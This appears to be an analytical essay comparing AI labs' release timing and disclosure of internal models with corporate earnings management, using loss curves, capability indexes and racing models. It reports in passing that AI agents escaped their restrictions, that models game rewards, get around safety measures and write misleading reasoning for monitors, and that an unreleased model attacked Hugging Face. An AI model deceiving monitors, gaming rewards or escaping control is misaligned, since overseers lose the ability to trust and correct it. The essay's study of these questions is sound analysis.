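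But firms that announce on Fridays may differ from other firms. *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Vedrashko, 2016) describes a simple way to check this by looking at how investors react to the same firms from Monday to Thursday. Firms that had ever announced on a Friday got weaker reactions on every weekday. Among those firms alone, reactions on Fridays were no different from reactions on other days. I find this a fairly convincing objection to the claim that investors stop paying attention on Fridays.

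Managers may choose the day of an announcement to hide bad news, even if this rarely works. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016), which studied weekdays and times of day, found that firms announce their worst results on Friday evenings and that insiders then trade in the direction of the news. *Don't File on Friday* (Simmons, 2014) describes research that found this timing doesn't work for profit announcements.

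Safety news may be easier to bury because thousands of investors aren't looking for it. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) found that when regulators issued drug safety alerts on a Friday, people shared them 34% less on social media and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. Friday alerts might concern less newsworthy drugs, so Vedrashko's objection could apply here too. It would still be worth checking on which weekdays labs publish risk reports and corrections to system cards.

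### Why announcements come in clusters

Companies in the same industry often issue bad news within days of each other. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) explains this without assuming that the firms coordinate. As in Dye's model of disclosure, investors don't know whether a silent firm has any news. The paper adds public information about the whole market, which arrives later, and a firm can publish before or after it.

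Suppose results are worth between 0 and 1 and outsiders value a silent firm at 0.41. A firm with a result of 0.35 stays silent. If bad public news then lowers the value of a silent firm to 0.30, the firm is better off publishing. Many other firms will be in the same position, so they will announce at around the same time. If good public news had instead raised that value to 0.50, the firm would have had even less reason to publish.

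A result of 0.45 is good enough for a firm to publish at once. But a firm that does so gives up the chance of being valued at 0.50 after good public news. If it waits and the news is bad, it can still publish and be valued at 0.45. While it waits, though, outsiders value it at only 0.41. According to Acharya's summary of the paper, this can produce a "blackout" before public news arrives, in which firms disclose nothing voluntarily.

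For an AI lab, the bad public news could be a rival's impressive launch, which makes a silent lab look as if it has fallen behind. The theory predicts that labs respond quickly to rivals' strong launches and hold back after disappointing ones. To do this, a lab only needs to have something ready to announce and doesn't have to speed up its research.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 is the best-known case that might fit this prediction. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December and told staff to postpone advertising plans and focus on improving the models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

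Before the launch, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned it for later in December, but that pressure from competitors had moved the date forward to about 9 December (reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*). IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some employees wanted more time to improve the model.

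OpenAI gave a different account. Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI said it had worked on the model for many months and that some customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn notes that the model must therefore have existed before the code red.

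These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5.2 in ten days, but it could have chosen to launch a nearly finished model sooner. The customer tests don't rule out a response to Google either, because three weeks before the launch was 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 Pro came out. If The Verge was right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, since the original plan was also for December.

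A shift of that size hardly affects the long-term trend. Mowshowitz's rough conversion of capability-index points into time would make 20 days worth about one point. The time between launches is more misleading. GPT-5.2 scored almost five percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and a reader could take this as a month's progress. But Simo said that OpenAI works on "multiple iterations of models at a time", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). If it developed the two models partly in parallel, the gap between their release dates is a poor measure of how long the improvement took.

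I think competition probably affected GPT-5.2's release date, given The Verge's report before the launch and the pressure OpenAI was openly under. But a lab that is losing customers has a commercial reason to ship a better product sooner, even if it isn't trying to manage appearances. To distinguish these motives, we would need to know whether GPT-5.2 was already good enough to release before Gemini 3 came out, and what OpenAI was waiting for.

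### The mathematics results of October 2026

Some of those missing dates are available in mathematics, where labs have disclosed when their models found certain proofs. Mathematicians also have a strong tradition of crediting whoever publishes first, which should discourage labs from waiting.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A count by publication date will show a jump of 372 problems in one day, however long the work took. If OpenAI had posted results on ten problems each weekday, the same work would have looked like more than seven weeks of steady progress. OpenAI therefore wasn't smoothing its progress by publishing everything together, whatever its reasons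 for doing so.

Checking the proofs can explain only part of any delay before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts. About 45% of them came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in October (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Three is a small share, but the withdrawals suggest that OpenAI didn't wait until every result was beyond doubt before releasing the batch.

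The dates are clearer for the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October, and OpenAI translated it into Lean, a proof-checking language, on 19 October. It published both versions a week later, on 26 October, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

A week is not long to write a readable paper, consult specialists and confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, which Lean can't do by itself. But OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory the same day, so it may have held some results for a few days to announce them together. A joint announcement would attract more attention than any one result, or spare the staff from preparing several announcements.

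The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic published its own refutation within days of OpenAI's. According to its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, though Anthropic still had to turn the algorithm into a finished paper.

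Two labs with similarly capable models may well solve the same problem in the same month, so the close discovery dates need no special explanation. The close publication dates need little explanation either, because once one lab publishes, the other has no secret left to protect and loses most of its claim to priority by waiting. This pattern resembles the clustering in Acharya's theory, but it can also occur when neither lab has deliberately delayed anything.

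In the cases with known dates, the delays lasted only days. They could decide who gets the credit, but they are too short to make a year of progress look slower. These cases are also a biased sample, since a lab is more likely to publish the discovery date when the delay was short.

### Racing to release

In theory, competition to release first can lead labs to launch early even when they would all prefer to wait. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two labs that start work at the same time and must each decide when to release. A system gets better the longer a lab works on it, but the first lab to release gets a share $\alpha$ of the market, which is more than half. The second gets $1-\alpha$ and can then take as long as it likes.

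In Qi's numerical example, a model's quality after $t$ years is $q(t)=1-e^{-t}$, where 1 is the best possible (Qi doesn't specify the unit of time, but years make the example easier to picture). The first lab gets 70% of the market and future profits lose value at a rate of $r=0.1$ a year. A lab with no rival would release at $t^M=\ln 11$, or about 2.4 years, when quality reaches 91%. With a rival, both labs release at the time $t^*$ when leading and following are equally profitable:

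$$\alpha\,e^{-rt^*}q(t^*)=(1-\alpha)\,e^{-rt^M}q(t^M)$$

The right-hand side is about 0.21, which is what a lab gets by coming second with a much better product. The left-hand side reaches 0.21 after 0.38 years, or about four and a half months, by which time quality has reached 32%. If both labs planned to release later than that, either could gain by releasing slightly earlier.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the numbers assumed, and few real labs would launch a product at a third of its potential. Qi also assumes that a better model is always safer, which makes sense if the danger comes from errors and missing safeguards, but not if it comes from what the model can do. The finding relevant to how labs manage appearances is that racing brings releases forward without any lab trying to mislead anyone.

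### Can a mandatory delay backfire?

Qi argues that a natural remedy, making labs wait for a set period between declaring a model finished and releasing it, makes things worse. If a lab must stop improving the model while regulators review it but still wants to release it on the same date, it has to declare the model finished earlier, so the public gets a worse model on that date.

Qi's equations don't support this conclusion. A waiting period of $\Delta$ years multiplies both the leader's and the follower's profits by $e^{-r\Delta}$. This factor cancels when we set the two profits equal, so each lab still freezes its model after 0.38 years. The waiting period therefore delays the release without changing the model's quality, which is roughly what the regulator intended.

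A delay can backfire in this way if something other than the rule fixes the release date. Suppose a foreign rival that doesn't have to wait will launch in nine months. Without the rule, a lab could launch just before the rival with a model of 53% quality. With a two-month wait, the lab must freeze its model after seven months, when quality is 44%. Under Qi's other numbers, launching first with the weaker model is worth about 0.29 to the lab, compared with about 0.21 for launching later with a better one, so the lab rushes.

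Qi acknowledges that the problem disappears if the lab can keep fixing the model during the wait. It also gets smaller if the rule covers the main rivals. Qi prefers a minimum quality standard because a lab can't meet one by stopping work early, but regulators would have to define quality well enough to enforce the standard.

### How surprising is a cluster of launches?

Qi's model predicts that labs will release at nearly the same time, and Qi presents November 2025 as the most striking confirmation. The paper counts four frontier models "within six days": Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. But the dates it lists run from 12 to 24 November, and the difference matters. If $n$ labs each launch once every $L$ days, at times that have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all their launches fall within $w$ days is

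$$n\left(\frac{w}{L}\right)^{n-1}$$

provided $w$ is at most half of $L$. For four labs that launch every 90 days, the chance is about 0.1% for a six-day window and 0.9% for a 12-day one. If we would have been equally impressed by any four out of six labs, there are 15 possible groups, and the chance rises to as much as 14% in each 90-day period. Labs may also share reasons to launch in November, such as finishing before the holidays. The cluster is mildly suggestive of racing at best.

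November 2026 was similarly crowded. 凤凰网科技's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026) reports that in a single week, OpenAI faced criticism of its newly released GPT-6.2, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic listed its shares and announced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Companies with this much news will often make two big announcements in one week. The timing would suggest that Anthropic saved the proof for its stock market debut only if we knew that the proof had been ready for a while.

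### Why a finished model might wait

Safety work can delay a release for months. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), summarising a Time cover story, reports that OpenAI paused training of stronger models after its agents escaped their restrictions, and that Astra's release had to wait until new safeguards were in place. When the article appeared in late August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released a new frontier model for nearly two months. An outsider who saw only the release dates, and not the reported safety delays, might have suspected the labs of hoarding models or concluded that progress had stalled.

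Computing capacity can also determine the launch date, because a lab needs enough of it to serve millions of users on the first day. Briefly's account of the GPT-5.2 launch lists server capacity, development problems and rivals' announcements as reasons the date might still change. A lab may also delay a capable model because it is awkward to use or needs supporting software that isn't finished.

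Several of these reasons can apply at once, so a lab can cite whichever sounds best. For example, a lab might delay an announcement by three weeks both because it needed more time for safety testing and because it wanted to wait for a rival's launch. A log showing when the tests ended would help to separate the two reasons.

### A test of release timing

Qi leaves testing the predictions to later work and suggests using databases of AI model releases. Release dates alone won't be enough, for the reasons above. A better test would record when each model was ready, when the lab released it, and what happened in between. Researchers could then check whether a finished model is more likely to come out on a given day if a rival has just launched, a share sale is approaching or lawmakers are about to hold a hearing.

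One way to write this is

$$h_i(t)=h_0(t-R_i)\,\exp(\beta_1\,\text{rival}_t+\beta_2\,\text{funding}_t+\beta_3\,\text{hearing}_t+\gamma\,\text{controls}_{it})$$

where $R_i$ is the day model $i$ was ready and $h_i(t)$ is the chance that the lab releases it on day $t$, given that it hasn't yet done so. The baseline $h_0$ allows this chance to change with the time the model has been waiting. The controls would include which lab it is, whether safety tests are still running and how much computing capacity is free.

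Suppose a model awaiting release normally has a 2% chance of coming out each day, and a rival's launch doubles that chance for two weeks. The chance of release within those two weeks then rises from about 25% to 44%. A standard approximation suggests that researchers would need around 65 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, if about half the models' waiting time fell in the two weeks after a rival's launch. Five labs with five major releases a year each would supply that many in under three years.

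The hardest part is defining when a model is "ready". It could be when training ends, when customers first get a version, or when the safety team approves the model, and researchers should report results for all three. Labs already reveal some of these dates by accident, as OpenAI did when it mentioned its early testers for GPT-5.2. To prove when a model was finished, a lab could give an embedded evaluator a hash of it, like the hashes Anthropic published for software flaws.

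The Friday studies suggest comparing each lab with itself. A lab that often launches soon after rivals may simply launch often, so researchers should test whether it is more likely to launch just after a rival does than at other times. They should also check the days just before rivals' launches. If releases cluster then just as much, labs are probably following a shared calendar or reacting to leaks. Researchers should also measure the capability gained rather than rely on version numbers, since a lab can call the same improvement 5.2 or 6.

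Labs choose their own funding dates, so a launch shortly before a share sale could mean that the lab timed the launch to suit the sale, or the sale to suit the launch. OpenAI postponed its listing to 2027, for example, and *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Altman's explanation that the company wanted to deal with rising safety concerns while it was still private. Hearings make a better test if lawmakers set the date before the model was ready. The test should allow for an effect in either direction, because a lab that fears new rules may hold back an impressive model until after the hearing, while one that wants them may release it the week before.

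Even if labs are found to release models in response to rivals' launches, they may simply be racing. Knowing how long each model had been waiting for release would help distinguish racing from holding models back. If a rival's launch mostly brings forward models that are still in final testing, labs are probably rushing to compete. If it mostly brings out models that passed every test months earlier, labs had been holding them in reserve.

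## How far are the labs' unreleased models ahead of what the public sees?

An AI lab's closest equivalent to a company's hidden reserve is a model that is good enough to release but isn't out yet. As in the bad-debt example, a company can build up a reserve by overestimating its costs in a good year, then draw on it in a bad one.

A company can also do this in the opposite order. If it underestimates its costs in a bad year, it borrows profit from the later year when the bills arrive. A lab can't borrow like this, because it can't release a model it hasn't built.

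### Why holding models back can only delay news

Suppose the true results over three periods are 2, 10 and 3, in millions of dollars of profit for a company or points gained on a capability index for a lab.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True result | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Steadiest series a company can report | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Company's reserve at the end of the period | −3 | 2 | 0 |
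| Steadiest series a lab can release | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Lab's unreleased gain at the end of the period | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

The company borrows 3 in the first period, then uses the good second period to repay it and save 2 for the third. The lab can't show 5, 5 and 5, because in the first period it would need a model 3 points better than any it has. The best it can do is hold back 3.5 of the 10 points and release them later. If $g_t$ is the true gain in period $t$ and $r_t$ is the gain the lab releases, then at every date

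$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t \;\le\; g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_t$$

A lab can therefore spread a big gain over later periods, but not over earlier ones. Suppose its true gains over three periods are 2, 4 and 9. If it releases everything by the end, it can't make those gains look steadier, because anything it holds back earlier makes the last jump bigger. To show gains of 2, 2 and 2, it would have to finish with 9 points unreleased. So holding models back can hide a slowdown, but it can hide an acceleration only if the lab's released models fall further and further behind its best one.

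Smoothing also requires a lab to predict its own gains. In the second period of the first example, the lab has to guess that its next gain will be only 3. If it expected another 10, it would have no reason to save anything.

A lab can announce a model before finishing it, and investors or customers may react as if it were already available. If the model turns out worse than promised, the lab loses credibility.

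### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. He included an unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants labs to adopt common limits based partly on loss.

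OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own source code, as *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and 0.732 for an internal model. If OpenAI used the usual formula, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra and 48% for the internal model.

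Most of that improvement is recent. OpenAI published figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

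The fit excludes the internal model, so we can use the trend to estimate how far ahead that model is. Its 0.029 lead over Astra is about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 rate, or almost 16 months at the earlier rate.

Pachocki's post also says he expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If the 2026 trend continued from the internal model, OpenAI would reach that range in about two and a half to four months.

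### Is the acceleration real?

Part of the bend in the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into fragments. If the newer method produced 5% fewer fragments from the same code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have about 5% higher loss per fragment. That would hide some real progress in 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the bend.

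A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining really did stall and then recover. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The timing matches the bend. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default hypothesis. If it is right, the true gains were uneven, and OpenAI didn't hide the sudden improvement, since the loss of its released models also fell steeply.

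The capability indexes are more puzzling. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own index. Smoothing by OpenAI would not explain why the loss trend shows a break and the ECI doesn't. Both series date models by their release, so holding a model back would have delayed the improvement in both.

METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. OpenAI's models made little progress on loss from 2023 to 2025 but learned to reason at length, and in 2026 pretraining improved quickly. An index that reflects both kinds of progress can rise steadily even if each comes in bursts, just as a company with two uneven businesses can have steady total profits without smoothing them.

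### What loss leaves out

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be. But it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same loss and very different scores. The figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts include several more cases:

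| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so the first four losses can't be compared with the last three. But within each company, models with almost the same loss differ by 10 to 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

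This limits what we can infer from the loss that OpenAI's internal model reached. A ten-week lead in pretraining could be a smaller lead in capability if OpenAI had not yet finished the reinforcement learning, or a larger one if it had improved its methods. OpenAI didn't publish an index score for that model, so outsiders can't tell which.

### How a lab could manage its loss

A lab could also deliberately make its loss look worse, with almost no downside. Labs normally lower the loss near the end of pretraining by reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each step. Kaplan points out that a lab could alter this schedule, train partly on a different objective, or measure the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Any of these would raise the loss, but the model could be just as good after reinforcement learning.

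Customers never see a model's loss or pay for it, so a lab gives up nothing by letting it get worse. To lower its score on a capability index, the lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. In accounting terms, changing the training schedule is real management, but the lab doesn't have to turn away sales or cut useful research, as real management usually requires.

A lab that wanted its progress to look faster could do the reverse and train on more text resembling the test set. There is no sign that either lab has manipulated its figures in either direction, but outsiders cannot recompute them because OpenAI's test set is private code and neither company releases the raw models that pretraining produces.

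### Anthropic's three internal models

Kaplan's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The charts are the best public evidence on the gap between internal and released models, because Anthropic gave both a loss and an index score for each internal model. The table compares these models with the best Claude model that Anthropic had released by the same month, using figures from an article in 机器之心. The article dates the release of Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, came out on 9 November, so the table lists the model under November.

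| | August | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
| AECI, released | 174.6 | 177.4 | 179.4 |
| AECI, internal | 175.8 | 181.8 | 186.3 |
| **Gap in AECI** | **1.2** | **4.4** | **6.9** |
| Loss, released | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Loss, internal | 0.238 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| **Gap in loss** | **0.010** | **0.012** | **0.012** |

In November, Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of the best one it sold, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The internal models gained 10.5 points in about three months, and at that pace it would take about two months to gain 6.9 points. At the slower long-run trend of 29 points a year, which dprkay (2026) uses in *dprkay's Shortform*, it would take nearly three.

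The gap seems to have been smaller before. In an earlier METR chart of the AECI that included some unnamed Anthropic models, dprkay found two that were 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress, ahead of public models with the same dates. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each pair came from the same pretraining run. If so, Anthropic has intermediate versions of its models and could use them to release part of a gain.

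The widening in the table is uncertain because the index has wide error bars. The August gap of 1.2 points could easily be zero. The gap in loss barely changed, which suggests most of the extra lead came from later training.

The August model's loss of 0.238 is almost identical to that of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, so it may have been an early version of the same model. Similar losses don't prove this, as the three Sonnet models show. But if it was, the model gained 3.6 points on the index before its release, and Anthropic was still improving it rather than holding back a finished product.

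The figures also allow a rough test for smoothing. Anthropic's released models gained 2.8 points from August to September, then only 2.0 over the next two months. If Anthropic had wanted to show steady progress, it could have kept up the pace of 2.8 points a month by releasing a model at 183.0 in November, well below the 186.3 it had reached internally. Even releasing September's internal model, at 181.8, would have made public progress steadier. Instead, public progress slowed while the gap between Anthropic's internal and released models grew.

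In this case, holding models back made progress look slower but not steadier. Three months of data from one company can't rule out smoothing in general, though. Kaplan's caption also describes the internal model with the lowest loss as the strongest that Anthropic has deployed internally, so the company may have a better one that its staff aren't using yet.

### Staff who don't want the models released

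In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' best internal models can be safely released. The story relies on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

Their worries have two main causes. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but it also makes them better at earning rewards without doing the task properly, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version of it for the monitors that read it. A company that can't see why a model acts as it does will struggle to show that the model is safe to sell.

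Mills' sources describe the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. We should be a little careful, since the sources are anonymous and calling a model dangerous also implies that it is capable. But several accuse executives of putting profit before safety, so they aren't simply repeating the company's message. The models' known results also support the sources' account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also behind some of the most serious safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

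This is hard to reconcile with a gap of only two or three months. Perhaps "far more powerful" is an exaggeration, or perhaps two or three months is now enough time to produce a model that can do research its predecessor couldn't. An index that averages many benchmarks may also fail to show a large improvement in a single field such as mathematics.

### Will the gap widen?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between labs' internal and released models to grow. If capability grows by 29 points a year, a two-month release delay hides about 5 points. If AI speeds up the research and the rate doubles, the same delay hides about 10. The gap could therefore widen even if a lab kept the same release process.

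Patel also expects the delays to get longer as releasing a model becomes more burdensome and less beneficial to the lab. Before a release, a lab has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in general skills that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All this takes staff and time away from building the next model. If each release threatens another group of workers' jobs, the lab may also fear a backlash from the public or the government.

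Patel thinks a lab that believes it can reach superintelligence first will expect to earn far more from that than from selling today's models for a few more months. On this view, the lab gains more by using its best model to do research than by selling it.

The weak point in this argument is that labs need a great deal of computing power to develop superintelligence, and customers pay for much of it. A lab that stopped selling its best models would lose customers to any rival that didn't, and a listed company would have to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders. OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 in late 2025 showed how quickly this kind of pressure can take effect.

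That pressure depends on how close the rivals are, though. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, 3 points below Fable 5.2. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the real gap may be smaller. But if Anthropic trusts these figures, it can lead the market without releasing its 186.3-point model. Patel's prediction is therefore most plausible when one lab has a clear lead and least plausible when two labs are level and both need customers.

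The index gaps in Kaplan's charts fit Patel's prediction, but they cover only three months. Patel wants to prevent the gap from growing by requiring labs to release a model before they use it to build the next one.

### Smoothing, caution or the cost of release

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back for safety, even if that hurt its own interests, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

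That remark suggests that caution may not fully explain why a lab keeps a model unreleased. Keeping a model inside the company is a good way to prevent customers from misusing it, but helps much less if the worry is that the model itself might deceive people or escape the lab's control, because the lab's own systems are among the most dangerous places to run it. Anthropic uses its strongest model internally, so it must either trust the model more than Mills' sources do or accept the risk because the model is so useful.

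The work needed to release a model probably also explains a good part of the delay. If the August model did become Fable 5.2, finishing and releasing it took about three months. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 at all, and Mowshowitz guessed earlier that Anthropic had never given it the broad skills a product needs. Both the delay and the decision not to release Model 2 could have happened without Anthropic considering how its progress would look.

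Smoothing is the explanation with the least support. Besides the test above, the released models count against it, because they show that Anthropic's progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of Anthropic's released models roughly doubled in late 2025, which anyone can see in the ordinary ECI without internal data. The blogger thinks this may be the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Whatever the cause, a lab that wanted its progress to look steady would have had to let the gap between its released and unreleased models grow for as long as the faster pace lasted.

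The two published loss curves are also evidence against concealment. No law required either company to publish, and both curves helped competitors. OpenAI's was unflattering, since it made the company's pretraining progress look almost flat for three years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August had already included a section on how it covers unreleased models. Kaplan's charts then showed customers that they were paying for a model 6.9 points behind the best one.

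The order of events also fits the theory of unravelling. Every lab sees its own loss during training, so once OpenAI had published, nobody could think Anthropic lacked the figures. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish too or explain why not, and it published within two weeks of OpenAI. Some readers have since asked Google to do the same.

But both labs chose the test text, the models to include and the date. Both were also arguing for a coordinated slowdown at the time, and a curve showing rapid progress makes that argument more persuasive. A lab that wanted lawmakers to feel less urgency might have withheld the same figures.

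## Do labs report just below the lines that would bind them?

Accounting researchers look for threshold-beating by plotting the results of thousands of companies on one chart and checking whether too many fall just on the favourable side of a threshold. AI labs have thresholds too, including legal limits on training compute and safety thresholds they wrote for themselves, and for most of these the favourable side is below.

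### Too few small losses

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, ran the classic version of this test on the annual profits of American companies from 1976 to 1994. They divided each company's profit by its stock-market value at the start of the year, so that large and small companies could be compared, and sorted the results into intervals half a percentage point wide. If nobody managed earnings, the number of companies should change smoothly from one interval to the next. They found fewer small losses and more small profits than that smooth pattern would predict.

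To measure the gap, they used the average of the two neighbouring intervals as the expected count. If $n_i$ of $N$ companies fall in interval $i$, and $p_i = n_i/N$, the test statistic is

$$z_i = \frac{n_i - \frac{1}{2}(n_{i-1}+n_{i+1})}{\sqrt{N p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{4}N(p_{i-1}+p_{i+1})(1-p_{i-1}-p_{i+1})}}$$

The denominator is the approximate standard deviation of the numerator, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose a chart covers 10,000 companies, with 150 in the interval just below zero, 180 in the next interval down and 260 in the one just above zero. The expected count just below zero is 220, so the actual count is 70 short. The standard deviation is about 16, so the statistic is −4.4.

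Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit. They also estimated that 8% to 12% of those facing a small fall in profit turned it into a rise.

Degeorge and colleagues tested their three thresholds (zero, the year-earlier profit and the analysts' forecast) on quarterly profits from 1974 to 1996. They compared the jump in the number of companies at each threshold with the jumps at nearby points. They found signs that companies managed their profits around all three, and avoiding a loss seemed to matter most. Companies that appeared to have raised their reported profit to reach a threshold did worse afterwards than similar companies, as we'd expect if they had counted later profits early.

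### Could the chart itself create the gap?

Durtschi and Easton challenged this evidence in *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto* (2005) and in a second paper in 2009. They argued that dividing profit by market value can produce the gap even if every company reports honestly, because investors pay less for shares in a company that makes a loss.

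For example, suppose 100 companies lose up to 10 cents a share and another 100 earn up to 10 cents, spread evenly. The loss-making shares cost $5 and the profitable ones cost $10. An interval of half a percent of the share price covers 2.5 cents for a loss-making company and 5 cents for a profitable one, so the first interval below zero contains 25 companies and the first one above it contains 50. The chart shows a sharp jump at zero, although no company has managed its earnings.

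Durtschi and Easton also objected that the chart leaves out any company whose share price from the start of the year is missing from the database, and companies with small losses were more likely to be missing one. When they measured profits in plain cents per share, more companies had lost one cent than had earned one.

Burgstahler and Chuk replied in *What Have We Learned About Earnings Management?* (2017) that the alternative explanations don't account for the evidence as a whole. One reason to prefer scaled profits is that a cent is a large miss for a company with 50-cent shares but a trivial one for a company with $50 shares. Counting in cents mixes companies that could easily have avoided a loss with companies that couldn't, which can hide a real gap.

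The scaling argument is convincing as a warning, since the example above needs only a difference in share prices. But it doesn't explain why companies also cluster around last year's profit and the analysts' forecast, where share prices are less likely to jump. Some of the gap at zero is probably real, though the estimate of 30% to 44% may be too high. Anyone who applies the test to AI should check whether the scaling affects both sides of the line equally and whether some models are missing from the chart.

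### Which side is the right one?

A company near break-even usually wants to report a profit, because a small profit looks much better than a small loss. Similarly, a lab wants its benchmark score to be above a rival's. But if crossing a safety threshold would require the lab to add safeguards or delay a release, the lab has a reason to want a result below that threshold.

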